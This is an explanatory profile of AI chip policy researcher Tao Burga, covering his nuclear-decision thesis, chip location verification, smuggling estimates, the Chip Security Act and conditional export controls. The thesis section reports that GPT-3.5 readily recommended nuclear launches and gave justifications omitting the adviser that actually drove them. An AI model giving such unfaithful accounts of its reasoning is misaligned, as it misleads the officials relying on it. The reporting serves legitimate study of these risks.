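# Tao Burga's path to AI chip security policy and work at the Institute for Progress

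## Education, early research and the move into AI chip policy

Tao Burga is a Technology Fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a non-partisan think tank in Washington, DC, that works on science and innovation policy. Much of his work concerns AI chips and the US rules on who may buy them. AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, are processors built for the data centres that train and run AI models. Training builds a model from data, and the largest training runs need many chips working together. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both take computing power, so a country that controls the supply of chips has some influence over who can build and use advanced AI.

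The US government uses that hold through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls at the Department of Commerce. These controls ban sending certain goods to certain countries, users or uses, or require a licence to do so. Burga later co-wrote a working paper on chips for another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes the main steps in restricting chip exports. In October 2022 the department restricted exports of AI chips and related hardware to China. In October 2023 it tightened the rules by requiring permission to export certain consumer graphics chips and extending the licence requirement to dozens more countries that officials suspected of diverting chips to China. The fear was that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons design and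 mass surveillance.

The rules have continued to change since. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how new licensing in January 2026 again made it possible to export NVIDIA's H200 chip to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through universities and South-East Asian middlemen.

### Student years

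Burga took a BA with honours in behavioral decision sciences at Brown University, with specialisations in national security and data, according to IFP's biography, *Tao Burga*. A page also titled *Tao Burga*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he later held a fellowship, gives more detail on his student years. He worked on human-robot interaction at Brown's Sloman Lab, improving institutional decision-making at Pivotal Research, and moral decision-making at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He also co-led Brown's AI Safety Team and helped teach an AI policy training programme. Neither biography gives dates for these roles.

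### The thesis on nuclear decisions

Burga's honours thesis was about automation bias, which means relying too heavily on a machine's advice, in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders. Leaving the final decision to a human, a common reassurance about AI in such systems, helps only if that person is prepared to overrule the machine. Burga's summary of the thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, describes a case in which an AI system wrongly reports that an attack is likely and leaders have no quick way to check. They may wait, and nothing happens. They may put their own forces on alert, which the other side sees as unprovoked and answers in kind, seeming to confirm the first warning. In a crisis that is already very unstable, they may strike first.

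Researchers cannot observe nuclear wars, so they use simulations. Burga built a simulation into a survey, modelled on the position of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alarm of incoming American missiles to be false. Each of 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, and participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch first.

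Some participants had only the indicators. The others also saw a risk assessment that they were led to believe came from a language model trained further on military data, but Burga had manipulated the assessments. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how far to trust themselves and the AI adviser. In the group Burga labelled "Robust AI", the adviser did well all four times. In the "Brittle AI" group it failed once, giving an absurdly high risk for a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the adviser put the chance of attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

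Of the people whose adviser had been reliable, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no adviser and 9.1% of those who had seen the adviser fail. With 113 people in total, those percentages fit only one set of counts: 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34, and 4 among 44. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few launches, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than threefold.

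The reliable adviser also raised people's own estimates of the risk, even though it used the same 25 indicators they could read themselves. A single earlier failure almost entirely removed the effect. This is the most practical finding in the thesis, since a military could stage such failures in training at little cost. But people were tested within minutes of the failure, so how long the lesson lasts is unknown.

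Burga then gave the survey to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each in every condition, for sixty runs in all. With no adviser, neither model launched in the test crisis. With a reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its stated reasons didn't mention the adviser and described the warning data itself as alarming. But GPT-3.5 never launched when given the same data without an adviser. An official who asked such a system to justify its advice could get a fluent answer that left out the real cause.

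Burga also compared launches across all five crises. GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than the human participants. GPT-4 also launched more often, but the difference (p = 0.025) missed the stricter threshold of 0.0166 that Burga had set because he was making several comparisons. The summary's opening claim that both models launched more readily than humans is therefore firmly supported only for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also seemed to launch at a lower estimated chance of attack, typically about 54%, compared with about 61% for GPT-4 and for people.

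Burga openly acknowledges the study's limits. The most serious is that no group received the same bad advice from a human. People might defer just as readily to a confident intelligence officer, in which case the experiment would have measured trust in advisers generally rather than in automation. Taking a survey is also very different from making decisions in a command bunker. About 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 7% knew much about nuclear security. All the results come from one test crisis, and Burga tested the language models with only one wording of the instructions and one configuration of settings.

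He does not claim to know which way the real effect would differ. Leaders facing an actual war might think harder than survey participants do, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress, have perhaps thousands of indicators to absorb, and have had months or years of good experience with the system.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are outdated, so their launch rates don't show how current models would behave. The experiment's findings about people remain more relevant, although those who now use AI every day may trust it differently from Burga's participants.

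Burga ends the thesis by recommending shared standards among the nuclear-armed states and a temporary moratorium on putting opaque AI models into nuclear decision support. He also recommends that operators experience simulated AI failures in training, and that governments compare candidate models with one another and with people before choosing one. Where a military uses several AI advisers, he would keep them separate, because the experiment suggested that one model can pick up another's mistake, and a human would then see several systems apparently agreeing. The training advice follows fairly directly from the data, but the case for a moratorium rests much more on how bad a mistake would be than on the 113 survey responses.

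### From psychology to compute

Burga next became a fellow at IAPS, a policy research group that operates under the legal and financial umbrella of Rethink Priorities, an American non-profit. There he switched to compute governance, which IAPS defines as the oversight and regulation of computational resources. In practice that largely means chips. He did his share of the CNAS working paper, which deals with security functions built into AI chips, as part of the fellowship.

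The fellowship had ended by the time the paper came out on December 11, 2024. At the time, CNAS described Burga as a junior research scientist at New York University, where he worked on forecasting the effects of advanced AI on society, and a nonresident fellow at IFP. The thesis summary cites papers from 2024, so Burga went from nuclear psychology to a published paper on chip security in less than a year.

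There is no record of why he took it, and the biographies list his posts in order without giving reasons. Burga ends his summary of the thesis by urging psychologists and other social scientists to study how people and AI systems interact, and he does not mention chips anywhere in the summary.

Burga's change of title at IFP meant a different role. According to IFP's *Team* page, nonresident fellows are typically students who help with projects in their field, whereas policy fellows are mostly full-time staff who write reports and deal with policymakers. Burga's list of IFP publications begins on March 17, 2025, with a set of recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan. In July 2026 IFP still listed him as a Technology Fellow, covering AI policy, export controls and innovation in AI security.

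Besides AI, IFP works on immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and how governments fund science. Its money comes from foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and most of it is not tied to particular projects. IFP accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments, so neither NVIDIA nor its competitors can fund Burga's writing about which chips NVIDIA may sell.

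### The collaborators

Burga has written most of his policy work with other people, and their backgrounds are quite unlike his.

Burga's most frequent co-author is Tim Fist, who directs IFP's work on emerging technology. An engineer, Fist was head of strategy at the AI hardware company Fathom Radiant and before that built machine learning systems at the software firm Eliiza, according to IFP's *Tim Fist*. He is also a doctoral candidate at Oxford. ITIF's *Tim Fist*, a speaker's page from another Washington think tank, lists his doctoral topic as AI chip security, which is also the technical subject of the working paper he wrote with Burga.

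The paper's third author, Vivek Chilukuri, runs the technology and national security programme at CNAS, which he joined in October 2023. Before that, he was a senior aide to Senator Michael Bennet, a member of the Senate's intelligence committee. Earlier he worked at the State Department.

Burga and Saif Khan both worked on IFP's reports of late 2025 about chip sales to China. Khan had advised the Secretary of Commerce on AI and critical technologies and been a director at the White House National Security Council, where his portfolio included semiconductors. IFP's page *Saif Khan* also lists work for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, degrees in physics and law, and practice as an intellectual property lawyer.

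Georgia Adamson came to IFP from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where she studied AI policy and US-China technological competition. She is a Technology Fellow, like Burga, but IFP's *Georgia Adamson* lists her as currently a senior policy adviser at the government's AI standards centre, in the Commerce Department.

### Work at IFP beyond chips

A fair amount of Burga's work at IFP concerns how the government should support and use AI research. In June 2025 he contributed to *Catalyzing a Golden Age*, IFP's response to a White House request for ideas on a national AI research and development plan.

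Two months later, Burga published *Preparing for Launch*, an essay with Fist and Tim Hwang, a senior fellow at IFP. They began with the sums that American companies were betting on AI, and expected spending on data centre construction to soon overtake spending on new offices. They argued that somebody should steer this investment towards science and security, and offered four principles. First, AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others that look similar, so projects should use its strengths. Second, stalled progress also does harm. Third, many scientific institutions need redesigning. Fourth, nobody knows how fast AI will develop, so policy has to cope with that uncertainty while trying to reduce it.

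The essay introduces the Launch Sequence, IFP's collection of proposals for concrete projects to speed up science or strengthen security. In January 2026 IFP turned the collection into a standing programme with a rolling request for proposals, to find such projects, work out their details and get them built.

Burga was also third of seven authors on *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues 2026), a report dated August 6. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research, or limit its speed if necessary. The report examined the letter's claims one at a time. Fist, Khan and colleagues found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating their research. They found mostly qualitative arguments for the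 claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good answer, and they could not rule those arguments out.

They propose that the government first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would shift its staff and computing power from that research to either wider use of existing AI or work on making further automation safer. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. In the meantime, the report recommends 23 measures chosen to be worth having even if the feared risks never arrive. A version published as a guest post on the blog Noahpinion credits Fist and Khan as the main writers, "with" Burga and four others, so the overall argument is more theirs than his.

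Several of the 23 measures are close to Burga's subject. Fist and colleagues want Congress and BIS to close gaps in the controls on AI chips. They also want a consortium of government and industry to build and test technology for verifying how AI hardware is used, and they ask BIS to keep track of sales of American chips. The last request addresses a problem described in the December 2024 working paper, which is that once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has it.

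## Checking where a chip is: location verification and other hardware mechanisms

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri begin the CNAS working paper with that blind spot. They explain that smuggling usually starts with a lawful sale to an approved buyer, after which the chips change hands several more times and some end up in China. In one case they cite, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China.

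Exporters try to catch such buyers by checking them against the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of organisations. But anyone willing to break the law can set up a new company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators can take years to expose it and add it to the list. Since officials can't tell honest buyers from fronts, they write rules for whole countries and classes of chip. Many harmless customers then need licences, and foreign manufacturers have a reason to drop American suppliers.

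The paper predicts that this will get worse. As chips and algorithms improve, it takes less hardware to build a model with a given dangerous ability, so rules meant to keep that ability out of reach have to cover more chips and more buyers over time. Security functions inside the chips could let officials focus on the buyers and uses that worry them.

The point about falling hardware needs also counts against the paper's own solution. If those needs keep falling, a fairly small number of smuggled chips will eventually be enough, however well officials target the rules. Better targeting can only spare honest customers and delay this outcome.

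Little of this was new in December 2024. The working paper summarises a longer January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, and repeats its recommendations. The paper's method for locating chips comes from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Asher Brass and Aarne published in May 2024. Burga helped bring these ideas to policymakers. There is no record of which parts of the paper he wrote.

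### How many chips reach China

When the working paper came out, the evidence of smuggling was mostly press reports, but there is much more now. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

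Epoch AI estimated that figure in two ways. In one, it adjusted a list of alleged diversions for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected cases. In the other, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market dealers inside China by the number of chips each might sell. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close. But the first depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI put between 10% and 80%, with a central value of 25% based partly on tax evasion. The second follows a method from an earlier CNAS estimate that Fist co-wrote, so it is not fully independent of Burga's collaborators.

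The alleged diversions alone total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up about nine-tenths of them. In the larger case, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, although it also alleges that most of what the front company ordered went there. These remain allegations, but a plea deal gives firmer evidence in the much smaller case of a company called Hao Global, in which 1,776 H100s are thought to have reached China.

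The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. According to the press investigation that Epoch AI relied on, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are unaccounted for.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about Megaspeed at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang insisted NVIDIA had complied with export controls and had found no proof against Megaspeed. But he said that chips often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months, and that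 Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let NVIDIA look inside all of them. NVIDIA's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The Justice Department is also investigating.

Huang had an obvious interest in describing the supply chain as too complicated to follow. Still, the working paper's first premise looks stronger than it did in 2024, because the world's leading seller of AI chips sent people to count them and couldn't account for tens of thousands.

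Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate leaves out chips that stay in other countries and serve Chinese customers over the internet, which US rules generally allowed at the time. A location check wouldn't flag those chips, because they are where they are supposed to be.

### Timing a signed reply

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a security function built into a chip or its housing that helps check or enforce rules on the chip's location or use. Similar functions are already common elsewhere. Google uses one to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use one to prevent cheating. For AI chips, the CNAS authors thought country-level location verification was ready to implement.

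The method they favour relies on delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a short message. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time puts a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

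Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 12 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, which would put the chip within about 1,200 km. A safer limit is 1,800 km, based on the full speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond), because a radio link can carry a signal faster than fibre. The chip therefore can't be in Hainan, the nearest large part of China, about 1,970 km from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland, about 2,200 km away. To rule out Hainan at the full speed of light, the server needs a reply within about 13 milliseconds.

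Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables take detours, routers are busy, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove the time that light needs to cover the distance. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is outside China, as long as nobody else can produce its signature. A slow reply proves very little and would still need follow-up, because the chip might be in China or might just have a bad connection.

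How well this works depends on geography. The working paper's example is a server in Australia checking chips sold to Indonesia. Indonesia lies between Australia and China, so a chip moved to China would be much farther from the server. Vietnam, where the authors also suggest using location checks, is much harder. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a server in the city would need an answer within about a millisecond to rule out China.

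Either the server or the chip can do the timing. If the server does it, the chip only has to sign messages. If the chip does it, it could slow itself down whenever it can't show that it is outside a restricted region. That would make enforcement much stronger, but the chip would need far better protection against tampering.

### Limiting what a chip can do

Export officials care about how chips are used as well as where they are, and the CNAS paper covers several mechanisms that address use. One of them, bandwidth bottlenecking, limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer could still run ordinary workloads but couldn't link thousands of chips to train a leading model. This would restrict inference much less, because inference often needs far fewer chips working together.

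With offline licensing, a chip needs a valid licence to run. The licence lasts for a set time or a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops. The authors say they do not want governments to be able to switch off chips remotely at will. But whoever issues the licences could refuse to renew one, which would have much the same effect after a delay. They suggest that several parties, including governments and companies, might have to agree on each licence, which would make abuse harder.

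Metering means recording things like elapsed time, the number of operations, power use and data sent to memory. If the record is hard to falsify, a user could prove, without revealing code or data, that a job was not a large training run. NVIDIA's chips already count many of these things, so the difficult part is making the counts trustworthy.

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri recommend that the government fund research on these mechanisms and on hardware security, partly through DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They also want the Commerce Department to ease export licensing for chips with approved security features, the subject of a separate essay by Burga. Finally, they want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry on common security standards for AI hardware, building on an existing standard that sets four levels of protection for secure processors.

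The paper acknowledges the main weakness, which is that commercial security mechanisms usually can't withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand. NVIDIA has said that the H100's protections don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A large smuggling operation, with money and thousands of chips, could be that kind of attacker. The paper suggests tamper-resistant enclosures, which needn't be perfect if breaking in is expensive or might destroy the chip. It doesn't endorse any particular design, and says that some of the mechanisms it favors may not work.

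### Objections and replies

The privacy objection has a precedent in the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, supposedly a security device, which had a built-in back door that let officials read private data. The CNAS report contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, which protects the owner by letting only legitimate firmware and operating systems run. A location check could be closer to the Secure Enclave, because a timed reply reveals the chip's maximum distance from a server but nothing about what the chip is doing. However, replies to several servers would narrow down the location, so privacy depends partly on how many servers there are and who runs them.

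A smuggler could also disconnect the chips from the internet. Under the simplest version of the scheme, the chips would keep running, but officials would learn whose chips had stopped responding if they knew which ones should be responding. The central chip registry that IAPS recommends would give them that information. A stronger measure would be to use chips that slow down when they can't prove their location, or licences that expire. Both depend on tamper resistance that current chips lack. Any such rule would also need to allow for honest owners who leave chips in boxes for months, as Huang said happens, or who keep their data centres off the internet for security.

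False location reports are the most serious technical worry. If somebody got hold of a chip's secret key, another machine close to the server could answer in its place, and the response time would no longer show where the chip is. The proposed defense is to keep the key inside a protected part of the processor and harden that part against attack. This should deter casual resellers, but it is unclear whether it would stop a government-backed operation. That uncertainty is the best argument for funding the proposed research.

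Cost is much less of a problem, at least at first. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, a small fraction of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment. The estimate doesn't cover hardened chips.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The remaining objection comes from the chip industry and has become part of a dispute in Congress over the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have stayed where they should be. When lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

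NVIDIA's engineers may have been more confident. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is not neutral, and even if NVIDIA can build the system, that doesn't mean it has been tested on large numbers of chips held by people trying to cheat. The industry has a fair point about testing, and Fist, Burga and Chilukuri had also warned that rushing out mechanisms without research and testing could mean sacrificing either security or ease of use.

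In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On November 30, 2026, it said it would make the software compulsory for customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for US government audits. This is a big step for NVIDIA, whose trade association was opposing compulsory tracking in March. But Huang told the Senate that smuggled chips come from "our customers' customers' customer", so a rule for NVIDIA's own customers may not cover those chips.

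The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add the bill and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for adding them on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Faisal. As of December 4, Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chances look good. The administration has been less enthusiastic. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the proper chip restrictions were already in place, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

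Even if the bill passes, it may not require the method the working paper describes. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, a term defined to include periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the department could choose audits and never require chips to respond to a server. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quoted text supports that reading. Rehman also objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that a company expecting inspectors can move the evidence before they arrive. The smuggler in Malaysia exploited the same weakness by keeping 2,400 chips on site until the inspectors had seen them.

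## Export rules that ease for more secure chips

The Chip Security Act would force chip companies to add some kind of check. In his 2025 essay *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes giving them a commercial reason to add one. The essay appeared in the collection *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*. He wrote the essay alone, so it is the fullest statement of his own position on export policy.

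Burga defines conditional export controls by two principles. First, restrictions should be lighter on products that are harder to smuggle or misuse. Second, BIS should specify the properties that would earn future chips lighter treatment, as well as classifying chips already on sale, and let companies work out how to build them. When BIS finds large-scale smuggling today, it tends to extend its controls to more countries. Under a conditional rule, it would still do so but would exempt chips with suitable security features. Those features may also keep limiting a chip after it has been smuggled, which a ban cannot do.

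### The loophole in the Diffusion Framework

Burga applied the idea to a new rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions by country. Companies from 18 favoured allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Yemen, fell into a middle tier. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, each middle-tier country could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, and companies that passed a security review could get more.

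Small orders did not count towards that national limit. The Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception let a company in a middle-tier country receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was roughly 1,700 H100s, worth about $42.5 million.

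Each new company got its own allowance, which created a loophole. In *An Action Plan for American Leadership in AI*, its March 2025 response to a White House request for ideas, IFP calculated that 60 shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could import about 100,000 H100s, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. The paperwork would cost a few thousand dollars per company, or a few hundred thousand in total, compared with about $2.5 billion for the chips.

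Burga proposed cutting the yearly cap on ordinary chips from 26.9 million TPP to 3.2 million, or about 200 H100s, for less trusted middle-tier countries. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the old cap. The lower cap would apply to countries that BIS had already restricted in October 2023, and to India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, which were possible hotspots for diversion to China according to earlier modelling.

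With a cap of 200, a smuggler would need 500 shell companies rather than 60 to get 100,000 chips. Registering them would still cost very little compared with the chips, but placing 500 believable orders without an exporter or official noticing would be much harder. A patient smuggler could settle for fewer chips, though. Smugglers could also register in a middle-tier country that wasn't on the list, where the cap would still be 1,700. Burga expected BIS to revise the list as location data showed where chips were going missing, but the list would always be somewhat behind.

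The lower cap would constrain honest customers more with each generation of chips, because it limits computing power and newer chips are more powerful. By CSIS's conversion, 1,700 H100s are equivalent to about 742 of NVIDIA's newer B200s or 449 GB300s. At the same rates, Burga's lower cap would allow fewer than 90 B200s or just over 50 GB300s.

### What a chip would need to qualify

Burga drafted the rule text himself. A certified chip would need protection against tampering and at least one of two abilities.

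The first route is to let the exporter and BIS check easily and regularly, perhaps every month, that the chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination. Companies could seek certificates on this basis 60 days after BIS published the rule, because timing a chip's replies uses functions that advanced chips already have. The second route is to make the chip much less useful for prohibited purposes, especially training AI models with military uses. For example, its operating licence might lapse, or its connections to other chips might slow. This route would open after ten months. Burga says elsewhere in the essay that some mechanisms may need years of research, so ten months is the earliest possible date.

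The tampering requirement applies immediately. The protection must either resist tampering or leave evidence of it, and it must be costly to defeat, ideally with a cost that rises with each chip altered. Because current chips are weak against physical attack, the 60-day route would be usable only if BIS accepted a fairly modest standard, such as forcing an attacker to extract a separate secret key from each chip.

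Chip companies would have to prove that their protections work. They could hire outside evaluators to attack the product, offer rewards for finding flaws, or release it gradually. BIS would judge the evidence with help from the Defense Department and NIST, and one approval would cover every identical chip. An exporter who learned that somebody had beaten the protection would have to report it immediately, and BIS could withdraw the approval.

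Burga rules out using certificates to ease sales to China or Russia, because a determined government with physical possession of the chips might defeat any of these mechanisms. He would offer the easier terms only to allies and neutral countries.

A chip with a location check and adequate tamper protection would qualify for the full 1,700 cap, and adding a way to limit misuse would not raise the cap further. The draft therefore gives companies a good reason to adopt the location check, which is cheap and nearly ready, but little reason to develop the harder features, even though it looked ahead in order to encourage that work.

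IFP's response to the White House, which IFP lists among Burga's publications, suggests a fix. Its Recommendation 10 outlines Burga's proposal in much of the same wording. It gives no figure for the lower cap, but says that stronger mechanisms could eventually become conditions for higher caps. Tying higher caps to stronger mechanisms would reward further research.

### The encryption precedent

Burga's main precedent dates from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies met strict encryption requirements. Consultants advised clients to meet the standard, and the separate rules on military exports later gained a similar exemption. The major American cloud companies now advertise services that comply.

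This is decent evidence that companies will adopt a security standard in return for lighter rules, but weaker evidence that they will invent one. Strong encryption already existed in 2016, and it protects data from outsiders who don't have the key. A chip's protection has to hold against its owner, which is much harder.

NVIDIA's own behaviour may be a better precedent. Export limits already depend on a chip's speed, and as IFP notes, the company designed its slower H20 for the Chinese market. Chip companies do redesign products around export rules when enough sales are at stake. But they may do only what a rule literally requires, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how well officials write it.

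### Four obstacles

Burga asks why BIS doesn't do this more often if it has the authority, and gives four reasons.

One is that officials can't easily write technical requirements for products that don't exist. He proposes stating goals and letting BIS decide what meets them, with exact formulas only for well-understood methods such as timing replies. This avoids locking in a bad standard, but a company deciding whether to spend years on a new security feature will find it harder to predict what will pass. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind these rules, BIS is supposed to make them "transparent, predictable, and timely."

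Burga says the next obstacle is credibility. BIS may lack the money and expertise to test security mechanisms itself, so he would have companies run or pay for the tests. Companies know their own products best, but the results would also determine whether they can sell more chips, so someone in government would still need the skill to spot a weak test.

BIS is short of staff and money, though Burga's approval process would be lighter than an existing one that examines chips shipment by shipment. He says conditional controls need no additional government spending, but this seems optimistic because several agencies would have to assess applications, read compliance reports and investigate breaches. In its response, IFP asked Congress to increase BIS's funding, noting that one shipment of smuggled chips had been worth almost twice the bureau's export enforcement budget. Congress has since raised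 BIS's 2026 budget by 23%, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for companies by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The last obstacle is that buyers might tamper with certified chips after export. Burga replies that his proposal only tightens the rules. If no company applied, less trusted countries would get fewer chips without a licence. If a certified chip turned out to be easy to crack, buyers could get 1,700 of them, as they could before.

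This is true of the cap, but it's true of export controls as a whole only if officials don't relax other restrictions because they trust the certificate. Burga allows for some relaxation, saying that the cap for certified chips could be set higher than 1,700 and that other versions of the policy could reduce restrictions overall.

Enforcement could also weaken while the written rules stayed the same. Burga says one benefit of location checks is that BIS could focus on chips that stop responding and not worry about those that keep reporting a permitted location. If a smuggler learned to fake the reports, inspectors would overlook the chips they needed to find. Burga thinks faking reports for thousands of chips would be very difficult and perhaps feasible only for a hostile government. That is plausible, but hostile governments are among the adversaries these controls are meant to stop.

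The feature that makes the proposal safe also limits its benefit to the industry. Burga presents conditional controls as a way to protect American companies' foreign sales, but his draft gives them no new sales. They benefit only in comparison with a stricter rule for every chip. That comparison was reasonable in early 2025, after a little over two years of steadily expanding controls.

### Requiring the features on every chip

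A simpler policy would require security features on all exported AI chips. Burga accepts this for well-understood mechanisms that current chips can already support, such as location verification. He objects to mandating features that still need research, which could slow chips down or make them too expensive. He and the sponsors of the Chip Security Act therefore hold similar views on location checks.

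A compulsory rule looks stronger for location verification. Under Burga's rule, a smuggler could avoid certified chips by ordering 200 ordinary ones through each shell company, and a universal requirement would cut off that supply. His caution makes more sense for experimental features, because a company that couldn't make one work would lose some sales but could stay in the market.

Neither policy would necessarily cover chips sold inside the United States. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involving at least $160 million worth of chips, the alleged smugglers used straw purchasers and American warehouses, according to Morrison Foerster. A cap on foreign buyers wouldn't have stopped those purchases, but a location check might have helped if the manufacturer had also put it in its domestic chips.

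### After the Diffusion Framework

BIS never tested the proposal. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Framework, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. For the next eighteen months, companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore generally needed no licence for AI chips, so smugglers there did not need the LPP loophole that had worried Burga.

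The framework had also included the closest thing to a working example of such a rule. Burga notes that companies seeking the larger middle-tier allowances had to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country, and that BIS named timed replies as one possible method. That condition lapsed in practice with the rest of the framework.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called on the Commerce Department and other agencies to work with industry on location verification, as BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China* reported. IFP had recommended something similar four months earlier, but there is no evidence that its response led to this. The plan did not offer easier exports for chips with this feature.

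In January 2026 the government eased an export rule, subject to conditions, though not the ones Burga had in mind. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and less advanced chips to China. It requires independent tests to verify the chip's performance specifications, although Morrison Foerster describe this condition as security testing. The security procedures it requires are the buyer's. The law firm Finnegan lists further conditions, including customer checks and a 50% cap on shipments to China and Macau, but none is a security feature in the chip. Burga had also specifically ruled out easing sales to China on the basis of chip security.

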